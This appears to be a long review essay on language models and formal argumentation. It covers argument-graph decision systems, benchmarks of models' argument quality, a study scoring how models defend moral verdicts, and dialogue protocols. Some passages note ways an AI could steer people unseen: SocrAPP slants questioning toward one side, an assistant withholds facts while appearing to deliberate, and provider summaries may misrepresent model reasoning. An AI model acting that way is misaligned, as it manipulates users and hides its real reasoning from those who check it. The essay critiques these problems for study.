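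Before any case arrives, ArgEval has a language model read the policy documents for a field, list the options they discuss, and build a general framework of arguments for and against each option. Every argument has a condition, such as a minimum level of patient fitness. When a case comes in, the model only has to extract the facts. The program deletes the arguments whose conditions the case does not meet, along with anything that attacks or supports them, and computes the strength of each option from the remaining arguments. All cases share the general framework, so correcting a score or a condition there changes the result wherever that argument applies.

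Dejl and colleagues tried this on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines and nine treatment options. They made up 360 patients by combining values of age, fitness, tumour location, a tumour marker and sex, then checked the resulting 3,240 recommendations against rules that an oncologist had reviewed. With the model Qwen3-30B, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, compared with 86.3% when the same model read the guidelines and scored each treatment directly. The measure is lenient, because a score between 0.25 and 0.5 counts as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

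With another model, gpt-oss-20b, direct scoring matched 87.8% and the versions of ArgEval ranged from 44.3% to 84.9%. Dejl and colleagues attribute this spread to the shared framework, since any flaw in it affects every patient. The effect of individual settings was hard to predict. In some versions, they gave the model an argument scheme, a template for a common pattern of reasoning, with critical questions that test it, such as whether the patient has any contraindication. The scheme raised the match rate from 69.1% to 80.1% in shallow frameworks but lowered it from 84.9% to 70.1% in deeper ones. ArgEval did take less computation to run, as every version generated less than half as much text as direct scoring.

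To test a correction, they picked a version with middling results and looked at one patient for whom it had ranked intensive radiotherapy and surgery above a suitable drug. For the radiotherapy, they raised the scores of the arguments against it and lowered those in favour. For the surgery, they reworded the descriptions that guide the model in extracting facts, because it had not identified a tumour in the thalamus as meeting the contraindications already in the framework. These few changes raised the match rate across all patients from 80.1% to 87.8%, or about 250 more correct recommendations.

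That is a large gain from one case, though the conditions favoured it. The researchers knew the right answers and made the changes themselves. The patients also differ in only five traits, so a correction for one was likely to work for many others. In a hospital, a mistaken correction would spread as far as a good one, so it matters who may edit the shared framework.

### Debates and fact-checking

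Each of these papers used its own tests, whereas *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared several methods on the same data, using a more recent language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the debate task, a system read a transcript with the result removed and predicted the outcome, such as which side won over the audience, whether the petitioner won in the US Supreme Court, or what Wikipedia's editors decided about an article. For the fact-checking task, it judged a claim using retrieved evidence.

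They also designed a method for each task. Qnt-Arg, the method for debates, has the model write arguments from each speaker's standpoint. It rates separately how valid each argument is and how relevant it is to its target. The claim's starting score comes from a "decision model", a system that returns probabilities for given answers and writes no text. DF-QuAD then computes the verdict.

Qlt-Arg fact-checks claims by treating each piece of evidence as an argument. If two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The program works out which pieces to accept (the grounded extension), and the language model gives the final answer after seeing all the evidence, the credibility scores and the list of accepted pieces.

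The table gives accuracy in per cent, with two layers of arguments for the debates and ten pieces of evidence per claim for the three fact-checking datasets.

| Method | Debates | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.4 | 78.6 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| Decision model alone | 77.0 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| Language model with evidence | – | 78.2 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
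| Decision model with evidence | – | 76.3 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| ArgLLM | 64.6 | – | – | – |
| ArgRAG | – | 68.7 | 62.3 | 79.5 |
| Qnt-Arg | 78.4 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 84.0 |
| Qlt-Arg | 75.4 | 80.3 | 77.9 | 82.0 |
| Qlt-Arg, only where evidence loses | – | 78.4 | 80.5 | 84.0 |

In the debates, ArgLLM scored almost ten points lower than asking the language model directly. One handicap was that its claims started at 0.5. But when Han and colleagues gave Qnt-Arg the same neutral start and merged its two ratings into one, it still scored 72.4%, nearly eight points more than ArgLLM. Arguments drawn from the participants seem more useful in these debates than the arguments the model generates for and against.

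The solver also improved accuracy. Its verdicts were correct 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% when a language model gave the verdict from the same arguments, scores and relations. The complete method still beat the decision model alone by only 1.4 points. Where the decision model was already at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The task is to predict who won, so a high score does not show that a system can tell who was right.

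One fact-checking question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the body of the same report attributed the tear to vomiting. Given only the evidence, the language model answered yes. Qlt-Arg gave the body text a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body text's attack on the headline succeeded, and the same model then correctly answered no.

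Such conflicts were uncommon. With ten pieces of evidence, the grounded extension accepted everything in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in those cases the graph added no information. Han and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses Qlt-Arg only when at least one piece of evidence is not accepted, and otherwise lets the language model answer directly from the evidence. This version beat the ordinary language model with evidence by 0.2 to 3.1 points in all six settings (five or ten pieces of evidence on each dataset). They adopted the rule after examining results on the same datasets, so the gains may shrink on new data. Without this rule, Qlt-Arg gained about two points over the ordinary model on CONFACT and lost up to 3.4 on the other two datasets. ArgRAG trailed the ordinary model in all six settings, by 3 to 16 points.

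### What a faithful explanation guarantees

Papers in this line of work call their explanations faithful, meaning that the explanation reflects how the system reached its decision. This is true of the solver's step, because anyone with the graph can redo the sum and get the same verdict. By contrast, the reasons a language model gives for its answer may not be the ones that produced it. Qlt-Arg loses this property because a language model makes the final decision and may disregard the graph.

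Even when the solver makes the decision, its guarantee depends on the graph it receives. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that guarantees from the formal layer are conditional on "the accuracy and completeness of the extracted arguments". The graph doesn't show why the model wrote these arguments and no others, or why it gave one a score of 0.7.

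The rating of the claim is the most troublesome of these numbers. Suppose the model rates "the assistant should tell the daughter" at 0.7 before it considers any argument. With the original scores, the claim ends at 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. When the father lowers the supporter to 0.5, the claim drops to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.63, and the verdict stays the same. To flip it, he would have to lower the supporter to about 0.3 or challenge the 0.7, which comes with no argument he could answer. The graph correctly shows him that this number decided the verdict. But designers who want accuracy have good reason to include the rating, since it raised accuracy by 13 points in MArgE. A system that starts from 0.5 gives the father more influence over the verdict but makes the verdict less accurate.

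Pointers to source passages let a reader check an argument's accuracy, such as whether the doctor really wrote that the pause was safe. They can't show whether an argument is missing, because an argument the model never produced has no pointer. ArgLLM prompts the model for only one argument on each side, so a second strong objection may never appear. The accuracy figures above can't reveal such gaps either, because they measure only whether the verdict was right, and even a false argument can happen to support the right verdict.

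### Whether people can use it

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) puts the method on a public website. Users type in a yes-or-no question and see the arguments as boxes joined by attacks and supports. They can move a slider to change a score, press a button to add an argument, or upload documents for the model to draw on. They can also type an objection into a chat, and the system turns it into an attacker or supporter. The app stops at two layers to avoid overwhelming users, but with a maximum of four attackers and four supporters for each argument, it still allows 72 arguments about a single claim.

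The paper describes a demonstration and reports no trial with users. The ArgLLM paper announced human evaluations as a next step, and the papers on MArgE and ArgEval leave them to future work. An oncologist reviewed ArgEval's list of treatments and the rules behind its labels, but this didn't test whether a clinician could find and fix an error unaided. Vasileiou and colleagues cite one relevant experiment in healthcare, which found that the format of an explanation affects how well patients and physicians understand it and how much they trust it. That finding is relevant to how to display a graph, but not to whether people correct one well.

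They also list what researchers would need to measure: whether checking the arguments takes less time than working alone, whether people and system together make fewer errors, how easily people find mistakes, and how much effort it takes. The scores are a further difficulty because, as the ArgLLM paper predicts, people will differ widely on how strong a given argument is. These differences can change the answer. In the father's case, with a neutral starting score, the answer is to tell his daughter if he rates the supporting argument at 0.65, but to keep quiet if he rates it at 0.55.

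## How good are the arguments that language models make themselves?

A solver can't repair a bad argument, so the systems just described depend on how well a language model argues and, in ArgLLM's case, on how well it judges its own arguments.

In 2019, before chatbots became common, IBM's Project Debater, built by a team under Noam Slonim, debated the champion debater Harish Natarajan in San Francisco on whether governments should subsidise preschools. The system had separate purpose-built components for searching several hundred million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, drawing on stock arguments about recurring themes, preparing rebuttals to points the opponent was likely to make, and arranging the material into speeches. The audience voted before and after the debate, and Natarajan won because more listeners moved to his side. A single language model can now attempt all these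 tasks from one prompt.

An audience vote measures how persuasive an argument is, not how good its reasons are. Philosophers of argument have developed ways to test the reasons themselves.

### Schemes, critical questions and three tests

Douglas Walton spent much of his career cataloguing argument schemes, the patterns that everyday arguments follow. The catalogue he published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008 contains several dozen. One of the most familiar is argument from expert opinion:

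- E is an expert in subject S.
- E says that A is true, and A belongs to S.
- So A is presumably true.

Each scheme comes with critical questions, which the arguer must be able to answer for the presumption to hold. For expert opinion they include:

1. Is E really an expert, and in the right subject?
2. What exactly did E say?
3. Is E trustworthy and free of bias?
4. Do other experts agree?
5. Does A fit the rest of the evidence?

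The argument that the father's pause is safe because his doctor says so follows this scheme. The second question is worth asking here because the doctor may have approved a pause of three days, not three weeks. A bad answer to any of the questions gives grounds for attacking the argument. In ASPIC+ terms, evidence that the doctor was misquoted undermines a premise, evidence that the doctor is biased undercuts the step to the conclusion, and a cardiologist's opinion that the pause is dangerous rebuts the conclusion.

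Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument* gives three tests for arguments of every scheme. The premises must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. "He felt fine yesterday, so the pause is safe" passes the first two tests but fails the third, because one good day is too little evidence. Sufficiency is the hardest test to pass, because an argument with irrelevant premises also fails it.

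### Recognising an argument and judging it

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of these skills in language models. It turns 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks and reports results for GPT-4.1 and ten open models from five families. The tasks cover five skills. In mining tasks, models find premises, conclusions and the relations between them. Perspective tasks include telling whether a claim is for or against a proposal. In quality tasks, models judge how good an argument is or which of two is better. Reasoning tasks include spotting fallacies and unstated assumptions, and generation tasks involve writing new text, such as a counterargument.

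The table gives F1 scores for four of the skills when the prompt included four worked examples. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Mining | Perspective | Quality | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.664 | 0.477 | 0.560 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.527 | 0.620 | 0.418 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.501 | 0.588 | 0.422 | 0.495 |
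| Qwen3 4B | 0.406 | 0.494 | 0.367 | 0.380 |

Judging quality was the weakest skill, and larger models gained least on it. Of the nine quality tasks, five offer two possible answers, three offer three and one offers six, so random guessing would average about 0.4 if the answers were evenly balanced. GPT-4.1 did not score far above that. The datasets may be partly at fault, since people also disagree about how good an argument is. Still, ArgLLM depends on this skill for its base scores.

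Asking the models to think step by step lowered the scores of most of the larger ones on the reasoning tasks. GPT-4.1 fell from 0.556 without examples to 0.465, and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.524 to 0.396. Ajjour and colleagues trace many of the errors to emotional language and to failures to follow the instructions. Qwen3 32B didn't finish its chain of reasoning in 78% of cases, which is a technical failure and little evidence of how well it understands arguments.

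For generation, they measured how similar each model's text was to a human-written answer. Every model scored between 0.79 and 0.87, so the measure barely separates good models from poor ones. In a more informative check, three people rated counterarguments to 50 posts from the online forum ChangeMyView on a scale from 1 to 5. The best of the four models rated, a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters that had been trained on this task, got 3.5 for how well it countered the post but only 2.7 for relevance. Its similarity score was 0.83, so a high similarity score is poor evidence that a model argues well.

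An earlier benchmark also found a gap between choosing an argument and writing one. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed premises or conclusions from real arguments and asked models to pick the missing piece from five options. On transcripts of the British political programme *Question Time*, GPT-4o averaged 54 out of 100 for chains of reasoning and 42 where one premise supports two conclusions. It reached 90 for chains in scientific papers, but there the wrong options came from all over a long text, so matching the topic was often enough. When GPT-4o had to write the missing piece, it scored 26, even though the two expert judges accepted answers that differed from the original. It mostly copied or joined sentences already in the text. The newer o1-preview, built for longer reasoning, scored 42 to GPT-4o's 32 on one of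 the harder multiple-choice tasks. Both models are now old, and so are those in ArgBench, the newest of which came out in spring 2025. The results are therefore better evidence of which skills lag behind others than of how good current models are.

### Fallacies and the trouble with easy data

More recent evidence comes from *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), part of Touché, a series of competitions on computational argumentation. It used Reddit comments and set three tasks: decide whether an argument is fallacious, name the type of a known fallacy, and classify a sound argument. The organisers chose sound arguments that resemble fallacies, so the data includes both legitimate and fallacious appeals to authority, for example.

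Teams could use either of two versions of the text. The base version only adds context so that each comment makes sense by itself. For the enhanced version, the organisers had the comments rewritten, using the correct labels, to make the fallacy or scheme clearer. In their example, a man complains about two unreliable Hondas, and the rewritten comment adds that two cars are "all the proof anyone needs".

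The table gives the best ranked F1 scores published by Touché (2026) and those of the organisers' language-model baseline on the base text.

| Task | Best, base text | Best, enhanced text | Baseline, base text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a fallacy? | 0.807 | 0.957 | 0.460 |
| Which fallacy? | 0.859 | 0.991 | 0.050 |
| What kind of sound argument? | 0.716 | 0.976 | 0.498 |

The scores on the enhanced text are weak evidence of understanding. A simple program that only weighs which words occur in a text scored 0.884 on the first task and 0.954 on the second, so the rewriting must have made the answers detectable from word choice alone. On the base text, the best system still misjudged whether an argument was fallacious about one time in five. An entry using RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, scored 0.737, about the same as one using the far larger Gemma 4.

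The untuned baseline model did no better than chance at separating fallacies from sound arguments, labelling 77% of each as fallacious. When asked for the type of fallacy, it answered "slippery slope" almost every time. The strong scores for naming fallacies also depend on the system being told beforehand that a fallacy is present, which a person who wants help with a suspicious argument doesn't yet know.

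In the third task, systems classified each argument by whether it was about what to do or what to believe, and by whether it relied on the subject matter or on a source, such as an authority. They did not have to identify individual schemes. The top-ranked system on base text scored only 0.182 for arguments that rely on a source. The published rates imply that the test contained five such arguments, so it gives almost no evidence about whether systems can recognise an argument from expert opinion.

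### Finding the right question

Recognising a scheme is useful mainly because it shows what to ask next. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) tested whether models can write good critical questions. They took 220 passages from the 2016 US presidential debates, Reddit comments on them, the BBC programme *Moral Maze* and public comments on airline rules. They used Walton's templates and a Llama model to produce 4,976 questions about these passages. Journalists and fact-checkers then marked 61% of the questions as useful, meaning that the answer could challenge an argument in the text. They marked the others as unhelpful if they were valid but unlikely to challenge an argument, and as invalid if, for instance, they were off topic or fitted any text.

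Eleven models then each wrote three questions about 34 passages held back for testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with just under 57% of its questions rated useful on average across three automatic scoring methods. The weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 42%. These figures are probably a little low, because a question with no match among those already marked counted as useless.

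The models tended to repeat themselves. Half the questions from the Qwen models followed one of two templates. One was to ask what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. That question is nearly always fair, but it often misses the weak point. Asking it about the father's doctor would produce the doctor's letter but would not settle how long a pause the letter allowed.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri also had language models mark the questions directly, using the annotators' guidelines but no marked examples to compare against. The models' agreement with people never exceeded 0.1 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.54. The judges were models from 2024, and later ones may well do better, but the result is a reason for caution about any study in which one language model grades another's arguments.

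### Defending a verdict on a moral dilemma

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) is the most detailed study of models' own arguments. It evaluates moral reasoning on questions where nobody agrees on the right answer. It scores how well a model defends its verdict when questioned, regardless of which verdict it reaches, so a model that weighs consequences and a model that follows duties can both do well.

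The study used 200 dilemmas from the deliberately ambiguous part of a collection called MoralChoice, with the two suggested actions removed from each so that models had to answer in their own words. Nine models went through four phases.

1. Response. The model reasons about the dilemma and then gives a verdict with a justification for the reader. The study treats the reasoning and the justification as two separate texts.
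2. Questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, identifies the main argument scheme in each text. It starts from a list of thirteen schemes and can choose from about 45 more if none fits. It then rewords the scheme's critical questions to refer to the people and stakes in the dilemma.
3. Defence. The original model answers these questions, once for its reasoning and once for its justification.
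4. Scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently mark each answer, and then the defence as a whole, on Govier's three tests. The marks are "not met", "partially met" and "fully met", which convert to 0, 0.5 and 1.

The questions in phase 2 come from Walton's templates, so the judge doesn't have to invent them. Because they are fair questions, the study does not cover how a model responds to fallacious pressure.

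Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 scored defences. OpenAI's encryption of GPT-5.4's reasoning removed 400, and refusals and technical errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778. A defence counted as failing if any test was "not met". The judges agreed on whether a defence failed in 89.6% of cases, and people settled the rest. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because only 18.2% of defences failed, and two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed on about 30% of the defences by Claude and Llama 3.3, the two models with most of the failures.

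| Model | Average score | Defences that failed a test | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
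| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

Most models defended themselves well. Every average is far above 0.5, the score for an answer that engages with a question without settling it. Fewer than 0.5% of any model's defences failed on relevance, and failures on acceptability were also rare. Nearly all the failures were on sufficiency, either because individual answers gave too little justification or because the defence as a whole left the questions open. Claude failed the test of overall sufficiency in 51.1% of its defences, yet its average equals DeepSeek's, so the ranking depends heavily on whether models are compared by average score or by failure rate. Llama often didn't follow the required answer format, which garbled the text the judges saw and probably lowered its scores.

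Both judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, were also contestants, so each could have favoured its own defences. Henselmans and colleagues discuss this for Claude and find it reassuring that GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on overall sufficiency about as often as Claude did. The same concern applies to GPT-5.4, which came first in a contest it helped to judge. Claude evidently failed few of GPT-5.4's defences too, since the two judges disagreed about whether a defence failed in only 0.5% of cases. But that comparison does not cover the choice between "partially" and "fully met", on which the averages depend. Judges from unrelated model families would make the ranking more trustworthy.

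### When qualification counts as failure

Henselmans and colleagues found that weak defences contained more hedging. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" appeared about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 in the others, and phrases such as "I think" or "unclear" were also more common. Length differed little, with a median of 738 words for defences with poor grounds and 767 for those with strong grounds. In only 2.1% of all defences did a model contradict itself or abandon its argument.

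The typical failure is a model that states a view and then, when asked a hard question, narrows the view without withdrawing it. Someone who does this at every difficulty is evading the discussion, but narrowing a claim can also be the right response to a good question. Suppose the home-care assistant decides to keep the father's secret and is then asked what it would do if his condition got worse. It replies that it would call for help if he had chest pain. That exception improves the position, but the reply might lower its score for sufficiency because the original justification didn't mention the exception.

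The rubric records whether a claim was narrowed, but not whether the narrowing was warranted. Searching for open concessions such as "you're right" did not help, since 96.7% of defences contained none. Claude's high failure rate could therefore mean either that it argues evasively or that it argues conscientiously. Reading a sample of its defences to judge whether the narrowing was warranted would do more to distinguish these possibilities than further scoring with the same rubric.

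### Reasoning and the version for readers

Henselmans and colleagues found that models' rougher reasoning stood up better than the polished justification that followed it. Across eight models (all except GPT-5.4), the reasoning scored higher on every test apart from the relevance of single answers, where nearly all marks were at the maximum. The advantage was consistent but small, at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

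Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models leave out trade-offs and possible failures when they write for a reader, although critical questions are about exactly these things. Another, more mundane explanation is that the model had more text to draw on when it defended its reasoning. The researchers had to paste the reasoning back into the conversation to ask about it, so the model had both the reasoning and the justification, whereas it had only the justification when it defended that. They acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. A simple check would be to paste the justification back in the same way.

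For two of the eight models, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "reasoning" was a summary written by the provider's software, and earlier research has found that such summaries can misrepresent the original. Outsiders get no readable reasoning from GPT-5.4. If the small advantage is real, people who want to challenge such a model's decision can see only the text that is harder to defend.

The models also argued somewhat differently in their reasoning than in their justifications. Value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it serves a goal that some value supports ("his safety matters, and telling her would protect it"), was by far the most common scheme in both. Argument from consequences, which judges an action by its results, rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to 16% of the justifications. Depending on the model, the scheme changed between the two texts in 20%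 to 42% of dilemmas. A reader who saw only the justifications would think the models were more concerned with consequences than they appear to be in their reasoning.

Some of these changes may come from the labelling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone assigned the schemes, and the two most common ones are similar, since nearly any appeal to safety can be phrased as a prediction about harm. Labelling the same texts twice would show how often the same argument gets a different label. Random mislabelling would be unlikely to double the share of one scheme, though, so the shift towards consequences is better supported than the figure of one dilemma in five.

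### From a good defence to moral competence

The first section took the distinction between moral performance (acceptable outputs) and moral competence (outputs produced for the right reasons) from a companion paper by the same team. The distinction goes back to a 2026 article in *Nature* by Julia Haas and colleagues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Noam Chomsky's contrast between knowing a language and using it, and describes three difficulties that Haas and colleagues see in testing for competence.

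The first problem, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce the pattern of moral reasoning from its training data without reasoning about the case. Another is that moral judgement depends on many considerations at once, including some that look relevant but aren't. The last, which they call pluralism, is that one model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and may not have a stable one of its own.

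Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests because they expect an imitation to break down when someone challenges its individual steps. Henselmans and colleagues designed their protocol as such a test. The models answered the critical questions well, which Henselmans and colleagues take as evidence against the strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, at least for these dilemmas.

A model that had memorised only verdicts, or only opening arguments, would have failed to defend its verdicts. But the internet is full of people answering objections, and Walton's questions are in textbooks, so training could also teach a model to imitate a good defence. The model gives its answers after the verdict, and nothing in the protocol shows that the reasons in them led to the verdict. A failed defence is therefore fairly good evidence that a model lacks competence, but a successful one is much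 weaker evidence of competence.

The protocol doesn't address pluralism either. A model might be able to defend either side of a case, as a skilled lawyer can. Researchers could test this by assigning each model the opposite verdict and asking the same kind of critical questions. If both defences scored equally well, the scores would measure skill in advocacy. There is already some evidence that models can have what Lazar calls analytical competence without practical competence. Henselmans and colleagues report that when the same models had to act as agents in the tests for *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, their verdicts did not meet basic conditions of coherence.

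The dilemmas also present the model with the relevant features already picked out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise moral tests that do this, and tests that never check whether a model notices that it needs more information. They propose scoring five abilities: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising gaps in what one knows. Walton's questions bear on the middle three, but they do little to show whether the home-care assistant would have noticed the full pill box, or asked whether the father's request for privacy covered his doctor.

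Henselmans and colleagues want future tests to include the people a decision affects, so that someone in the exchange can accept or reject a concession. The father could then say whether chest pain is a fair exception to his request, and the assistant could get credit for offering it.

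## What rules should a machine follow in a discussion?

The father can accept or reject an exception to his request only if the assistant proposes it, waits for his answer and then follows that answer. People learn such habits by talking to one another, but a machine's designers have to choose its rules, and the right rules depend on the discussion's purpose.

### Kinds of dialogue

Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by purpose in a 1995 book. The table follows Walton's later summary in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*.

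| Type | What starts it | What each participant wants | What the dialogue is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | a conflict of opinions | to persuade the other | settling or clarifying the issue |
| Inquiry | a need for proof | to find and verify evidence | proving or disproving a claim |
| Deliberation | a practical choice | to coordinate goals and actions | choosing the best course of action |
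| Negotiation | a conflict of interests | to get what they most want | a settlement both can live with |
| Information-seeking | a lack of information | to get or give information | exchanging information |
| Quarrel | a personal conflict | to hit out at the other | bringing the deeper conflict into the open |

A move can be proper in one type and improper in another. In a persuasion dialogue, each side may present only the information that helps its case, as a lawyer does. In a deliberation, participants have to share what they know even when it counts against their own proposal. If the assistant wants the father to ring his doctor and leaves out that the doctor has allowed short pauses before, it is acting as an advocate while he thinks they are deciding together. Threats are another example. "Lower the price or I'll go elsewhere" is normal in a negotiation, but as Walton points out, a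 threat is generally out of place in a discussion about whether a claim is true. (Threats of violence are wrong in any of them.)

Dialogues often change type midway. In Walton's example of a helpful shift, two agents deliberate about how to hang a picture, decide on a hammer and a nail, and then negotiate over who fetches which. A shift can also be harmful, as when a pay negotiation turns into a quarrel and ends in a strike. Walton's earlier paper *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1992) explains several fallacies as shifts of this kind, including the personal attack and the slippery slope.

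It can be hard to tell which type a real conversation belongs to. Walton quotes a consultation in which a doctor recommends treatment for hepatitis. The patient says he feels well and has always avoided drugs. The doctor answers that the virus can cause no symptoms for 30 years, that the treatment works in 80% of cases, and that they can stop if the side effects are too severe. The patient agrees. Walton treats this as deliberation, but the doctor had decided on the treatment before hearing the patient's reasons, and began by saying that basically all the other patients were having it. I would call that persuasion about an action, which Walton's scheme also allows. The label matters to the patient because in a deliberation he could expect to hear about the alternatives.

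### Moves, commitments and an end

A protocol specifies which moves a participant may make at each point in a dialogue. Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* lists the moves that most formal systems share, the typical replies to each, and how each move changes the speaker's commitments.

| Move | Typical replies | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| claim p | ask why, claim the opposite, concede p | adds p |
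| ask why p | give reasons for p, retract p | none |
| p, since S | question or concede a premise in S, give a counterargument | adds the premises in S |
| concede p | – | adds p |
| retract p | – | removes p |

The system keeps a public list of each participant's commitments, called a commitment store. Prakken stresses that the list need not match what anyone privately believes. Designers can therefore hold a language model to its commitments without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

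The second row contains the duty to answer a challenge or withdraw. In Walton and Krabbe's own system, a participant whose assertion is challenged must give at least one argument for it in the next move. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have asked why every claim should carry this burden. Walton replies that the duty helps an audience, who will think less of a speaker who can't defend what he said. An assistant in a private conversation has no audience, so the pressure to defend or withdraw has to come from the user or the design.

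In Prakken's running example, Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he says that it has an airbag. She concedes that it does but claims that the car is still not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that the reports exist but objects that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga does not answer this objection and argues instead that the car's top speed is very high. Paul then retracts his claim. He remains committed to the claims that the car has an airbag, that the newspaper reports exist and that newspapers are unreliable about technology, while Olga is committed to the claim that the car is not safe and to all her premises.

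Under one common rule, the dialogue ends when one side gives up its point of view. Other systems stop after a fixed number of turns, or when the participant whose turn it is has no permitted move. Prakken's protocol also determines who is winning at every stage. It evaluates moves as grounded semantics evaluates arguments, except that a move also stands if the other side has conceded it. The first speaker is winning as long as the opening claim stands. Prakken admits that participants can lie, and can delay defeat by continuing to attack.

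The commitment store shows that Paul dropped his claim but not why. The protocol treats the withdrawal the same way whether Olga's point about speed convinced him or he was tired of arguing.

### Reasoning together

Most formal protocols model persuasion, in which one side wins and the other loses. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) argues that people and AI systems should conduct inquiries together instead. Its notion of inquiry includes deciding what to do, so much of it is deliberation in Walton's terms. In these dialogues, several participants can contribute premises to one argument, and a participant may attack her own argument, which persuasion protocols do not allow.

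In their first example, an assistant uses a user's budget and her taste in weather and landscape to propose a week at a beach resort in either Dubai or Miami. She prefers Miami. When the assistant asks why, she says that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. The assistant then plans the trip to Miami.

The proposals for Miami and Dubai both follow the scheme of value-based practical reasoning, with pleasure as the value. She can take only one of the trips, so the two arguments attack each other and at first neither wins. Her preference for Miami is a claim, and when asked "why?" she must support or withdraw it. She supports it by answering one of the scheme's critical questions, whether the action would harm some other value. Her answer is a new argument that attacks the one for Dubai. Nothing attacks this new argument, so it defeats the argument for Dubai,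 and the argument for Miami stands.

The assistant has learned something about her values that it can use for later trips, but I think it gave in a little early. Someone who cares about labour practices would presumably want to know about those at the Miami resort too, and a partner in an inquiry should have raised the question.

In the second example, a user proposes that abortion should be illegal. A program called SocrAPP asks why, and she answers that abortion ends a life early. It asks why that matters, and she adds that all humans have a right to life, which completes her argument. SocrAPP then points out that a ban would violate a woman's right to choose. The user replies that the right to life takes precedence, which defeats the objection for the moment. SocrAPP asks why it takes precedence, and her original claim lapses until she can defend this ranking. The ranking is now open to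 challenge like any other claim, whereas in basic ASPIC+ the user simply enters it. If nobody can settle which right comes first, the discussion may move on to consequences, and SocrAPP offers studies which found that giving women the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say that the system should explore the ethical options without persuading the user of any. But SocrAPP directs every challenge at one side, and the only finding it mentions favours the other. A user who began by defending legal abortion should face equally hard questions about the right to life. The commitment store would not reveal this slant, because asking "why?" adds nothing to the asker's commitments. A program could therefore steer a whole conversation without asserting anything it would have to defend.

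Modgil's earlier *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* argues that a machine should discuss values with people instead of following the popular approach of inferring them from people's actions, because people do not always act ethically and are often unsure what would be right, especially about new technologies. He also describes the formal result that such a dialogue should achieve, which is that a claim wins exactly when it is the conclusion of an argument that stands in the graph built from everything the participants have asserted. This holds only if the participants make every permitted argument that can be built from those assertions, which a tired person will not do.

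### Habermas's conditions

The protocols say little about who may join a discussion. Habermas does, in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), where he adopts rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

1. Everyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, may prevent anyone from using these rights.

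Habermas thinks that people already presuppose these conditions when they argue seriously. For example, someone who claims to have convinced a group after sending the objectors out of the room has misunderstood what convincing means. In his ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a discussion that meets these conditions.

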